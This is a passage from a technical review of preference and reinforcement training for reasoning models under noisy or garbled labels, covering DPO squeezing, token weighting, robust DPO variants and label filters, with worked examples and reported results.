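Pushing down the bracket lowers its probability by less than 0.001 but raises the wrong answer's by 0.08, mostly at the expense of the right answer. Pushing down the realistic mistake instead has the intended effect.

If the preferred step has 16 at the same point, the side effects on the other logits cancel, and the update raises the probability of 16 from 0.30 to 0.54. This cancellation ends at the first token where the two steps differ. After that, the rejected step's tokens follow different text and receive only the downward push.

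Ren and Sutherland proved the effect for a simple classifier and looked for it in language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs of general responses. During DPO, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell along with that of the rejected ones. To find out where the probability went, they tracked the text formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data.

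Ren and Sutherland conclude that squeezing is worst when the rejected text is already unlikely, which would make garbled text the worst kind of rejected step. But they used ordinary rejected responses, so the size of the effect for garbled steps is unknown.

The shrinking factor does not reliably end the harm. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that squeezing grows late in DPO, because by then training has made the rejected text unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, reports that the factor often fails to suppress the gradient from rejected responses that are too easy.

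Ren and Sutherland propose fine-tuning the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT favoured the resulting model over the standard one in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%. If the rejected steps are garbled, this fine-tuning would teach the model to write garbage before DPO begins, so removing those pairs looks safer. Removing all rejected text would probably go too far, since *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that learning from it may help DPO generalize better than ordinary fine-tuning.

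### When the two steps are too similar

Probability can move to unintended text even when both steps are well formed. The softmax example treated logits as independent, but a real model computes them all from one internal vector, so changing one logit changes others.

Suppose one dimension of that vector measures how affirmative an answer is, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 2. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the vector in the direction −1 − (−2) = 1. A move of one unit changes the logits by −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". The margin between "No" and "Never" improves because the logit for "Never" falls further, but the only logit that rises is the one for "Yes".

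Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed this in real models in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" over "Never", using one prompt at a time. Averaged over ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In a larger experiment, they used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the preference pair were refusals. After training, the model's refusal rate had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

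Their similarity measure, the CHES score, predicts which pairs cause the problem:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

Here $H^+$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred response, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected response. On a set of general preference pairs, the probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

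Pairs such as 36 − 20 = 16 and 36 − 20 = 26 share almost all their text, so this problem could affect the pairs that step-level training needs. Removing bad text wouldn't solve it, and rambling could make it worse, because the unadjusted score tends to be higher when the rejected response is the longer one. Razin and colleagues did not test reasoning steps, and they note that the shift is often harmless in general instruction-following.

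### Unlikely tokens in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning applies the same softmax gradient to a model's own samples. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the solution gets that advantage.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, proved that the size of a token's gradient lies between two bounds proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. When they updated a 7-billion-parameter model using only tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities of likely tokens changed more than when they updated those likely tokens directly. Training should raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage, but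 ordinary training did so for slightly fewer than half of those with a probability above 0.75.

Their simplest remedy multiplies each advantage by a weight that falls with the token's probability:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{new}} = \left[\alpha p + (1-\alpha)\right]\hat{A}$$

With α at 0.3, a token of probability 0.001 keeps 70% of its advantage, and one of probability 0.9 keeps 97%. A second method, Lopti, updates the unlikely tokens first and then the likely ones, so the second update can repair damage from the first. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the two methods gave a 3-billion-parameter model relative improvements of 35.9% and 38.5% over GRPO. On mathematics benchmarks, the average gains were only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

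The experiments show that unlikely tokens reduce what the model learns from other tokens, but not that unlikely tokens are usually bad, since many of them were presumably sound.

### When garbage is marked as preferred

If a wrong verdict makes a garbled step the preferred one, training raises that step's probability. The model in the earlier example gives 16 a probability of 0.90, 26 a probability of 0.05 and the stray bracket 0.001. One gradient step of size 1 toward the bracket raises its probability to 0.006, but also lowers 16 to 0.79 and raises 26 to 0.10. The logit of the most likely token falls furthest, so rewarding a garbled step also makes ordinary mistakes more common.

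DPO's factor limits how much one such pair can change the model. Once the bracket is six times as likely as before, the factor falls to about 0.33, unless the rejected step's probability has risen too. But the effects of similar pairs add up, and off-topic text can start from a much higher probability than a stray bracket. If a model already begins a new exercise after 10% of its answers, a few pairs in which the preferred step does this could make it much more frequent.

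The same failure occurs in reinforcement learning when a solution contains garbage but reaches the right answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this positive-credit contamination. In one of its examples, a model starts to restate a geometry problem as a table, drifts into corrupted formulas, Korean text and the word "Daisy", then restates the problem properly and answers correctly. The garbage received the solution's advantage of 2.65, the largest the method can give with groups of eight solutions and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. A solution gets this value when it is the only correct one in its group.

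In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 marked local errors in rewarded solutions during the first 50 updates of a small model. The errors persisted throughout, with between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens marked at each checkpoint.

Their remedy, TACO, reduces the credit for tokens that are much less likely than the model would expect at that point. Its risk score simplifies to:

$$r = -\log p - H + \log \alpha$$

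Here $-\log p$ is the token's surprise, $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, and α is 0.01. If $r$ is positive, the token's credit is multiplied by $1 - 0.9(1 - e^{-r})$, which is always more than 0.1. Negative advantages stay unchanged.

In the four-token example, the entropy after "36 − 20 =" is 0.40. The bracket has a risk of 6.91 − 0.40 − 4.61 = 1.90 and keeps 23% of its credit. The false answer 26 has a risk of −2.01 and keeps full credit, so TACO, like other probability-based methods, misses fluent errors. A rare but correct term with a probability of 0.001 also keeps full credit if the model's probability was spread over many tokens at that point, with an entropy of 3.

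TACO raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.2 points compared with GRPO on four models. On the three models where Lou and colleagues also tested the advantage reweighting of Yang and colleagues, TACO was about 2 points better. For the smallest model, the averages were:

| Treatment of rewarded tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.6% |
| TACO | 31.7% |
| Less credit for low probability, ignoring entropy | 29.8% |
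| No credit for tokens that TACO flags | 29.1% |
| Less credit for random tokens | 27.0% |

Low probability alone is therefore a weak guide to which tokens should get less credit. Giving flagged tokens some credit also worked better than giving them none, which suggests some of them were useful.

### OptProver: weighting tokens in formal proofs

In formal proofs, software can identify broken steps with certainty. In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean about mathematical optimization. Each step is a tactic, a command that changes what remains to be proved. The model proposes several tactics at each point, Lean runs them, and a search continues from the promising ones.

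The search results give each tactic a grade. A tactic gets 2 if it belongs to a completed proof, 1 if it is valid but its branch runs out of search budget, and 0 if it causes an error. Li and colleagues illustrate the middle grade with this inequality for positive $u_i$ and $v_i$:

$$\sum_i \left(u_i \log\frac{u_i}{v_i} - u_i + v_i\right) \ge 0$$

Lean accepts a tactic that splits off $\sum_i v_i$, which is obviously positive. But the remaining sum can be negative, as with a single term and $u = v = 1$, where it equals −1. After this step, the model can no longer finish the proof by showing that each part is non-negative.

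Li and colleagues build each preference pair from a state on a completed proof. The tactic that led to the proof becomes the preferred step. The rejected step comes from a sibling branch and is either an error or a valid tactic that did not lead to a proof. They acknowledge that some rejected tactics might have succeeded with a larger budget, so these pairs contain some label noise.

#### Low perplexity and usefulness

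Li and colleagues first fine-tuned an existing prover on formal versions of two textbooks, and it proved fewer theorems than before. The average perplexity was 2.88 for the real analysis text and 3.20 for the convex analysis text, compared with 2.61 for proofs the model had found itself. Keeping only samples with a perplexity below 5 reduced the damage slightly but didn't prevent it. They conclude that low perplexity doesn't make data useful, because a model can learn a textbook's style without learning which tactics advance a proof.

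A limit of 5 is loose when the averages are around 3, so the experiment gives little evidence about the most predictable samples. The inequality example supports the conclusion better, since the model may assign a high probability to the useless split.

#### The token weights

High perplexity causes the opposite problem in preference training. To keep unlikely tokens from dominating the update, Li and colleagues give each token a weight based on its perplexity under the reference model:

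$$w_t = \text{clip}\left(\left(\frac{\tau}{\text{PPL}_t + \epsilon}\right)^{\alpha},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

A single token's perplexity, $\text{PPL}_t$, is 1 divided by its probability, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With their settings of α = 1 and τ = 1.08, the weight is simply 1.08 times the probability, up to a maximum of 1:

| Reference probability | Perplexity | Weight |
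|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.054 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The DPO loss then uses a weighted average of the token log-probabilities instead of their sum:

$$\log \tilde{\pi}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_t w_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_t w_t}$$

For `36 − ) } =`, the five weights are 0.864, 0.972, 0.001, 0.011 and 0.002. The weighted average is −0.20, compared with −3.61 without weights, and the last three tokens have less than 1% of the total weight.

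In ordinary DPO, the shared opening "36 −" cancels out of the margin. Dividing by the total weight gives it 99% of the weight in the broken step but only 38% in the correct one, so the update lowers the probability of a correct opening. The same could happen with Lean tactics that start alike.

#### Results and cost

Li and colleagues tested each version on 400 optimization theorems. Pass@1 and Pass@32 are the shares proved within budgets of 1 and 32 search attempts:

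| Version | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prover | 13.25% | 32.00% |
| After fine-tuning that includes its own new proofs | 28.75% | 50.00% |
| Plus DPO | 31.00% | 52.00% |
| Plus DPO with utility ordering | 36.25% | 53.50% |
| Plus DPO with perplexity weights | 36.25% | 54.25% |
| Plus DPO with both | 37.75% | 55.25% |

Most of the improvement came before preference training. At Pass@32, the full method proved 13 more theorems than ordinary DPO, a modest gain given that a single score has a standard error of 2.5 points. At Pass@1, it proved 27 more, which is stronger evidence. The model also kept its general ability, solving 49 of ProofNet's undergraduate problems at Pass@32, up from 42.

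Changing τ tests whether the weights matter:

| τ | Position among token perplexities | Lowest probability with full weight | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 25th percentile | 1.00 | 36.00% | 54.00% |
| 1.08 | median | 0.93 | 36.25% | 54.25% |
| 2.42 | 75th percentile | 0.41 | 32.75% | 53.25% |

The first two settings differ by one theorem on each measure. The highest τ, which suppresses unlikely tokens least, resulted in 14 fewer proved theorems at Pass@1 than the median. This supports using the weights, although separating their effect from that of averaging would require a run with every weight equal to 1.

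The weights also reduce the influence of text that the model needs to learn. Optimization proofs use definitions such as `prox_prop`, which describes a type of minimum. If the reference model gives the first token of this name a probability of 0.01, the token gets a weight of only 0.011, even though it is correct. Fine-tuning before preference training reduces this problem by making many new terms familiar to the model. Realistic mistakes also lose influence. The wrong answer 26, at a probability of 0.05, gets a weight of only 0.054, so training on the pair works mainly by raising the probability of 16.

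### Which steps to penalize

Weights can also apply to whole steps. *Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) penalizes only the first wrong step. The model writes four completions from each step, and the first step from which all four fail becomes the rejected one. The preferred text is a complete correct continuation from the step before.

Their reason for sparing later steps is that penalizing sound ones, such as the baker's 26 ÷ 4 = 6.5, could make the model less coherent. They tested the choice on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

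| Training pairs | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solutions | 74.83% | 34.92% |
| Reject the first wrong step, prefer a full continuation | 78.47% | 37.68% |
| Reject the first wrong step and everything after it | 75.89% | 36.82% |
| Reject the first wrong step, prefer only one correct step | 75.74% | 35.76% |

Not penalizing the later steps gained 2.6 points on GSM8K, where the standard error is about 1.1, and 0.9 on MATH. The method can still pick the wrong step. If the model succeeds from a sound but difficult step only 10% of the time, all four completions will fail 66% of the time. Yet using up to 32 completions didn't improve results for a Mistral model. Preferring full continuations also risks reinforcing any off-topic text after the answer.

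*Full-Step-DPO* instead trains on every step of both solutions and multiplies each step's gradient by a weight. For step $i$ with PRM score $r_i$, the weights in the preferred and the rejected solution are:

$$\alpha_i^w = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \qquad\qquad \alpha_i^l = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}$$

Training gives more weight to high-scoring steps in the preferred solution and to low-scoring steps in the rejected one. The PRM's training labels come from final answers alone to save computation, so every step of a solution gets the same label.

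With γ at 0.5, the value used in the experiments, and invented PRM scores, the two methods divide the penalty for the baker's faulty solution as follows:

| Step | PRM score | Self-Explore | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 36 − 20 = 26 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 26 ÷ 4 = 6.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.35 |

The PRM has limited influence at this setting. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so no step can have more than e^0.5 = 1.65 times the weight of another. A garbled step in a preferred solution therefore keeps at least 61% of the weight of a perfect step, even if the PRM scores it 0. A higher γ would reduce that weight further, but accuracy fell when γ was too high.

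*Full-Step-DPO* reports these MATH scores:

| Starting model | Before | Whole-solution DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

The advantage over Step-DPO is clear on Llama and small on the two stronger models. The methods also used different pairs, so the loss function may not explain the whole difference. Whole-solution DPO lowered Qwen2's score by 33.9 points, whereas Lai and colleagues found that it slightly improved a 7-billion-parameter model. The drop may therefore come from the training settings or the pairs.

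Self-Explore and Full-Step-DPO have not been compared directly, but they treat garbled text differently. If a rejected solution becomes garbled after its first wrong step, Self-Explore leaves the garbled part out. Full-Step-DPO gives that part the largest weights if the PRM scores it lowest, so it pushes down hardest on very unlikely text, where squeezing is worst. But if the garbled step is itself the first wrong one, Self-Explore puts the whole penalty on it.

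## Losses and filters made for wrong preference labels

Several methods change the DPO loss or filter the data to limit the influence of pairs with swapped labels. Researchers have tested most of these methods on whole answers to general instructions, usually after deliberately swapping some labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about reasoning steps.

### Conservative and robust DPO

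In the simplest noise model, every pair has the same probability ε < 1/2 of having swapped labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compares two losses based on this model. The ordinary DPO loss at margin m is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m). Swapping the two steps reverses the sign of the margin, so the swapped pair's loss is ℓ(−m).

Conservative DPO, which they credit to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, mixes the two losses. Robust DPO, their own method, subtracts the second from the first and rescales the result:

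$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With ε at 0.2, the conservative loss is 0.8ℓ(m) + 0.2ℓ(−m) and the robust loss is 1.33ℓ(m) − 0.33ℓ(−m).

The derivative of the conservative loss with respect to the margin is σ(m) − 0.8, so the loss is smallest where σ(m) = 0.8, at a margin of 1.39. The loss is 0.50 there and rises to 0.65 at a margin of 3. Training therefore pulls larger margins back down, which keeps conservative DPO from pushing the probability of any label to 1.

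The subtraction in robust DPO is easiest to follow with ten pairs that all compare 36 − 20 = 16 with 36 − 20 = 26. Eight prefer 16 and two have swapped labels. If m is the margin in favour of 16, the total loss is

$$8\left[1.33\,\ell(m) - 0.33\,\ell(-m)\right] + 2\left[1.33\,\ell(-m) - 0.33\,\ell(m)\right] = 10\,\ell(m)$$

The ℓ(−m) terms cancel, and the total equals the ordinary loss on ten correctly labelled pairs.

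Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the bound on the trained model's shortfall grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Training therefore needs 2.8 times as many pairs at a 20% flip rate, and 25 times as many at 40%, to reach the same bound as with clean labels. The proof covers a simplified model, roughly equivalent to training only the last layer of a network. They also report that robust DPO withstood added noise better than ordinary and conservative DPO on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data.

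The two losses treat an individual pair very differently. This table gives the strength of the push toward the labelled preference, leaving out the constant β:

| Margin | σ(m) | Ordinary DPO | Conservative, ε = 0.2 | Robust, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

Robust DPO gives every pair a larger gradient weight than ordinary DPO does, including pairs with swapped labels, and that weight never falls below 0.33. It relies on correct pairs to outweigh similar swapped pairs. If a large model memorizes each pair separately, the correct pairs can't offset the swapped ones, and robust DPO keeps training the model toward the wrong labels. Conservative DPO would also teach the model those labels, but it would stop once the model's confidence in them reached 0.8.

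### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate as known in their proofs and propose choosing it by cross-validation in practice. The ten subtraction pairs show what a wrong guess does. The true rate is 20%, and each entry gives the probability of preferring 16 at which training settles:

| Assumed rate | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
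| 10% | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.68 | approaches 1 |
| 30% | 0.62 | approaches 1, and the push never fades |

Ordinary DPO already settles at 0.80 here because two of the ten pairs are swapped. Conservative DPO settles lower because it also assumes that some labels are wrong. If the guessed share of wrong labels is below one half, a bad guess can't make the model prefer 26; it mainly weakens the preference.

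Robust DPO is more sensitive to the assumed rate. If the rate is too low, some contamination remains. If it is too high, the method subtracts more contamination than the data contains, and the total loss falls without limit as the margin grows. At an assumed rate of 30%, the average push toward 16 never drops below 0.25, however large the margin. Training can then keep changing the model long after it has learnt the comparison. Early stopping would limit the damage, but the loss doesn't show when to stop.

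### A separate flip probability for each pair

A single flip rate is a poor description of step labels, since labels from rollouts are much less reliable on hard problems. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a probability for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA}} = -\log\left[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\right]$$

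where p = σ(m) is the model's probability for the labelled preference and $\varepsilon_x$ is the pair's own flip probability. The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing this label after a possible flip.

A small logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon_x$ from the lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards of the two responses. For each feature, it uses the average of the two values and the size of their difference. Training alternates between this regression and the language model.

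The push toward the labelled preference is the ordinary DPO factor, 1 − p, multiplied by

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x}$$

With a flip probability of 0.2, the push at a margin of −3 is only 0.12, compared with 0.95 in ordinary DPO. A pair that strongly contradicts the model therefore loses most of its influence, whether the label or the model is wrong. At a flip probability of 0.5 the push is zero, and above 0.5 it reverses, so training moves the model towards the response labelled as rejected.

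Xu and colleagues measured how often the trained model ranked the two responses correctly on unmodified test pairs. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the results on two datasets of general preferences were:

| Method | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped | HH Golden, no added flips | HH Golden, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.22% | 51.87% | 98.89% | 58.63% |
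| Conservative DPO | 67.20% | 53.93% | 99.24% | 60.87% |
| Robust DPO | 70.13% | 47.67% | 96.80% | 56.80% |
| FA-DPO | 73.05% | 70.77% | 99.61% | 98.83% |

FA-DPO loses almost no performance when 40% of the preference labels are flipped, but Xu and colleagues chose the flips in a way that favours it. They scored every pair with a logistic model built on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, and flipped all pairs that scored above 0.8. The flip probability correlated at 0.95 with the average length of the two responses. The flips were therefore concentrated in a recognizable part of the data, where reversing every label is correct. To make the test harder, the researchers let FA-DPO use only the length features, but length was evidently a strong clue to which labels had been flipped.

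Scattered label flips would be harder for FA-DPO to handle. Its features are the same whichever response is labeled as preferred, so it can't single out a swapped pair among similar pairs with correct labels. If 30% of the pairs with long responses had swapped labels, FA-DPO could only reduce the influence of all pairs with long responses.

The columns without added flips are closer to ordinary use. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO's ranking accuracy was 4.8 points higher than ordinary DPO's, but its responses beat the starting model's no more often (66.85% of the time, compared with 67.00% for ordinary DPO).

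Training the regression before it guides the language model also improved accuracy. With 20% of the labels flipped on HH Golden, accuracy was 97% to 99% with this initial phase and 77% to 85% without it.

Other methods estimate the reliability of each label without relying on length. *RE-PO* uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating how likely each label is to be correct and training the model with those estimates. For example, if 20% of labels are swapped and the model gives a labelled preference a probability of 0.1, the label has a 31% chance of being correct by Bayes' rule. *DPO-PRO* instead allows for a range of possible preference probabilities, which penalizes confidence where the preference signal is weak.

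### SelectiveRM: leaving inconsistent samples unmatched

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on individually scored responses instead of pairs. Their method, SelectiveRM, compares each labelled sample with the model's predictions and leaves out the samples that fit worst.

The comparison uses optimal transport, a way to match two sets of points at the lowest total cost. Matching sample i to the prediction for sample j costs

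$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat{r}_j)$$

A fixed language model computes the vector $z_i$, which represents the meaning of a text. The second term is the loss between the label $r_i$ and the predicted score $\hat{r}_j$. The sum of the terms is small if the matched texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. Ordinary optimal transport must match every sample, whereas SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the total, and unmatched samples don't affect that update.

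If the reward model gives a score of 0.9 to each of three nearly identical, correct subtraction steps labelled 1, 1 and 0, the losses are about 0.11, 0.11 and 2.30. When all three count, the wrong label accounts for most of the total loss. When κ is two-thirds, the method matches the first two steps and leaves out the third.

#### The noise estimates

To choose κ, SelectiveRM needs an estimate of the noise. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source library that flags labels which conflict with a classifier's predictions, and divided the number of flagged samples by the total. They report these estimates for five public datasets:

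| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

These figures show how often the labels and a classifier disagree, not how often the labels are wrong. Pan and colleagues don't name the classifier or its settings. A classifier that couldn't predict a two-way preference at all might disagree with about half of the labels, even if every label were correct. The 47.77% for SHP could therefore reflect a hard prediction task, disagreement between people or wrong labels. A low figure doesn't prove the data is clean either, because a classifier that has learnt a systematic labelling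 error will agree with the wrong labels. None of the five datasets consists of reasoning steps.

#### Results, and similar steps with opposite labels

Pan and colleagues treated the three datasets with the lowest estimates as clean and flipped 20% of their labels. They set κ to one minus the noise rate that Cleanlab estimated. The mean squared error on unmodified test labels was:

| Version | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
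|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Matching all samples, using text similarity | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
| Leaving samples out, ignoring text similarity | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM, with both | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Most of the improvement comes from leaving samples out. The best competing method reached 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062, so SelectiveRM's lead is small. Pan and colleagues designed SelectiveRM for noise that varies by example, but these tests used fixed flip rates for positive and negative labels.

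Pan and colleagues' theory assumes that similar texts should get similar scores. Reasoning steps often violate this assumption. For example, "36 − 20 = 16" and "36 − 20 = 26" differ by one digit but should get opposite labels. Suppose a dataset contains nine copies of the first step, labelled 1, and one copy of the second, labelled 0. If the text vectors barely differ, the reward model may predict about 0.9 for all ten. The correctly labelled mistake then has the highest loss, so the filter removes it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the filter can miss noise that resembles a consistent pattern.

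SelectiveRM also doesn't remove steps for having strange text. It can match a garbled step to the prediction for that same step, and the match isn't penalized for text difference because the text is identical. The step stays in the data if its label agrees with the prediction, which is harmless when the label is 0.

### Perplexity and margins as signs of a wrong label

PerpCorrect, a 2024 method by Kong and colleagues, uses perplexity to look for swapped labels. It first trains a language model on a small set of trusted preferences, then subtracts the perplexity of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. A large positive difference suggests a swap, so the method reverses the label. It also adds its most confident cases to the trusted set and retrains the model.

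The rule works on the baker's subtraction. The step ending in 16 has a perplexity of 1.1 and the one ending in 26 has 2.0, so a pair that wrongly prefers 26 has a difference of +0.9. But a gold step from an outside author may have a perplexity of 4 because its wording is unfamiliar to the model. If it is paired with the model's own fluent mistake, which has a perplexity of 2.0, the difference is +2.0 and the rule would reverse a correct label. Trusted pairs from the same sources might teach the model to account for who wrote a step, but a small set may not be enough.

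*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the DPO margin instead. It trains a model on all the pairs once, then ranks the pairs by how much more the training raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. In the standard setting, the next round keeps the top 70% and replaces the other 30% with pairs of the model's own responses, which the model ranks by the same measure. Later rounds average the measure over two successive rounds so that one round's quirks don't dominate.

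The method relies on neural networks' tendency to learn common patterns before they memorize exceptions, so a swapped pair should still have a low or negative margin after one round. Like relabelling rollouts with a PRM, this helps only if the model is right more often than the label when the two disagree.

Ko and colleagues swapped 20% or 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback and trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. SeRA beat ordinary, conservative and robust DPO on most of the benchmarks, and its lead over ordinary DPO was much larger than with the original labels. This suggests the filter helps against random swaps, although SeRA also adds new responses, which the simpler losses don't. On HH-RLHF without added noise, DPO repeated over several rounds scored 63.0, the filter alone scored 65.4 and the full method scored 66.1, so most of the gain there came from the filter.

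In step data, a large margin can be a sign of a malformed rejected step. In the earlier examples with β at 0.4, a useful subtraction pair reached a margin of 0.73 after training, while a pair that rejects the broken string `36 − ) } =` reached 1.84. SeRA would therefore favour the second pair.

#### Large or small margins

Other researchers recommend the opposite, training on pairs with small implicit margins, because the model has yet to learn them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, examine the conflict between this rule and another popular one, which favours pairs with large explicit margins. An explicit margin is the difference between the scores that a separate reward model gives the two responses. The two rules can give opposite verdicts on the same pair, so Huang and colleagues combine them into one measure,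 the alignment potential:

$$M_{AP} = \left|r(y_w) - r(y_l)\right| - \left|\hat{r}_\theta(y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(y_l)\right|$$

The first term is the explicit margin, which comes from the reward model, and the second is the implicit margin, which comes from the language model. The potential is high when the explicit margin is large and the implicit margin is small.

The absolute values protect against wrong labels. In one pair from the paper's data, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the language model scored the right one 5.5 points higher. Plain subtraction gives 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so the mislabelled pair would look extremely valuable. With absolute values, the potential is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

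The next table compares this pair with two invented ones:

| Pair | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | SeRA | Small implicit margins | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already learnt | 6.0 | 5.5 | keeps | drops | 0.5, drops |
| Not yet learnt | 6.0 | 0.5 | may drop | keeps | 5.5, keeps |
| Wrong label | 6.2 | −5.5 | drops | drops | 0.7, drops |

All three rules drop the wrong label but treat correct pairs differently. SeRA discards difficult pairs to get cleaner ones, while the alignment potential requires a reward model good enough to identify the difficult pairs worth keeping. Huang and colleagues found that models trained on the 40% of pairs with the highest potential did better than models trained on an equal share chosen by either margin alone. GPT-4 also agreed more often with the labels of pairs chosen with the absolute values than without them. But a mislabelled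 pair still gets a high potential if the language model is unsure about it, because the implicit margin is then small.

The effect on garbled steps depends on how the method calculates the implicit reward. Before training, DPO's implicit margin is zero for every pair, so the ranking depends only on the reward model, which may score a sound step far above a broken string. SimPO, a variant of DPO that Huang and colleagues also use, calculates the implicit reward from average log-probability, without a reference model. For the correct subtraction, the implicit margin is then 3.51β against the broken string and 0.58β against the realistic mistake. Because this margin is deducted, the pair with the broken string is less likely to rank first.

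### Trials on reasoning data

Two groups have applied the fixed-rate losses to reasoning. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) worked with individual steps, taking the preferred ones from the solutions supplied with GSM8K. For the rejected ones, they had a weaker model, such as the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, write the next step given the problem and the steps so far.

Lahlou and colleagues recognized that a weak model sometimes writes a correct step, so they tried robust DPO. They report that it didn't improve performance, but give no figures. It probably didn't help because it corrects for flipped labels, which are a different error. When the weak model writes a correct step, the supplied solution is still right too, so the true flip rate is close to zero and any positive guess is too high. Robust DPO then pushes down the weak model's correct step harder than ordinary DPO would,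 and the push never fades.

Lahlou and colleagues had more success when they made sure that the rejected step was wrong. They took the supplied step, replaced each digit with a random one and repeated this until the result differed from the original. They left out steps without digits. An 11-billion-parameter Falcon model scored as follows on GSM8K:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.66% |
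| Fine-tuning on the supplied steps | 55.43% |
| DPO, rejecting supplied steps with random digits | 58.91% |
| DPO, rejecting Gemma's steps with random digits | 53.68% |
| DPO, rejecting Llama-7B's steps with random digits | 56.10% |

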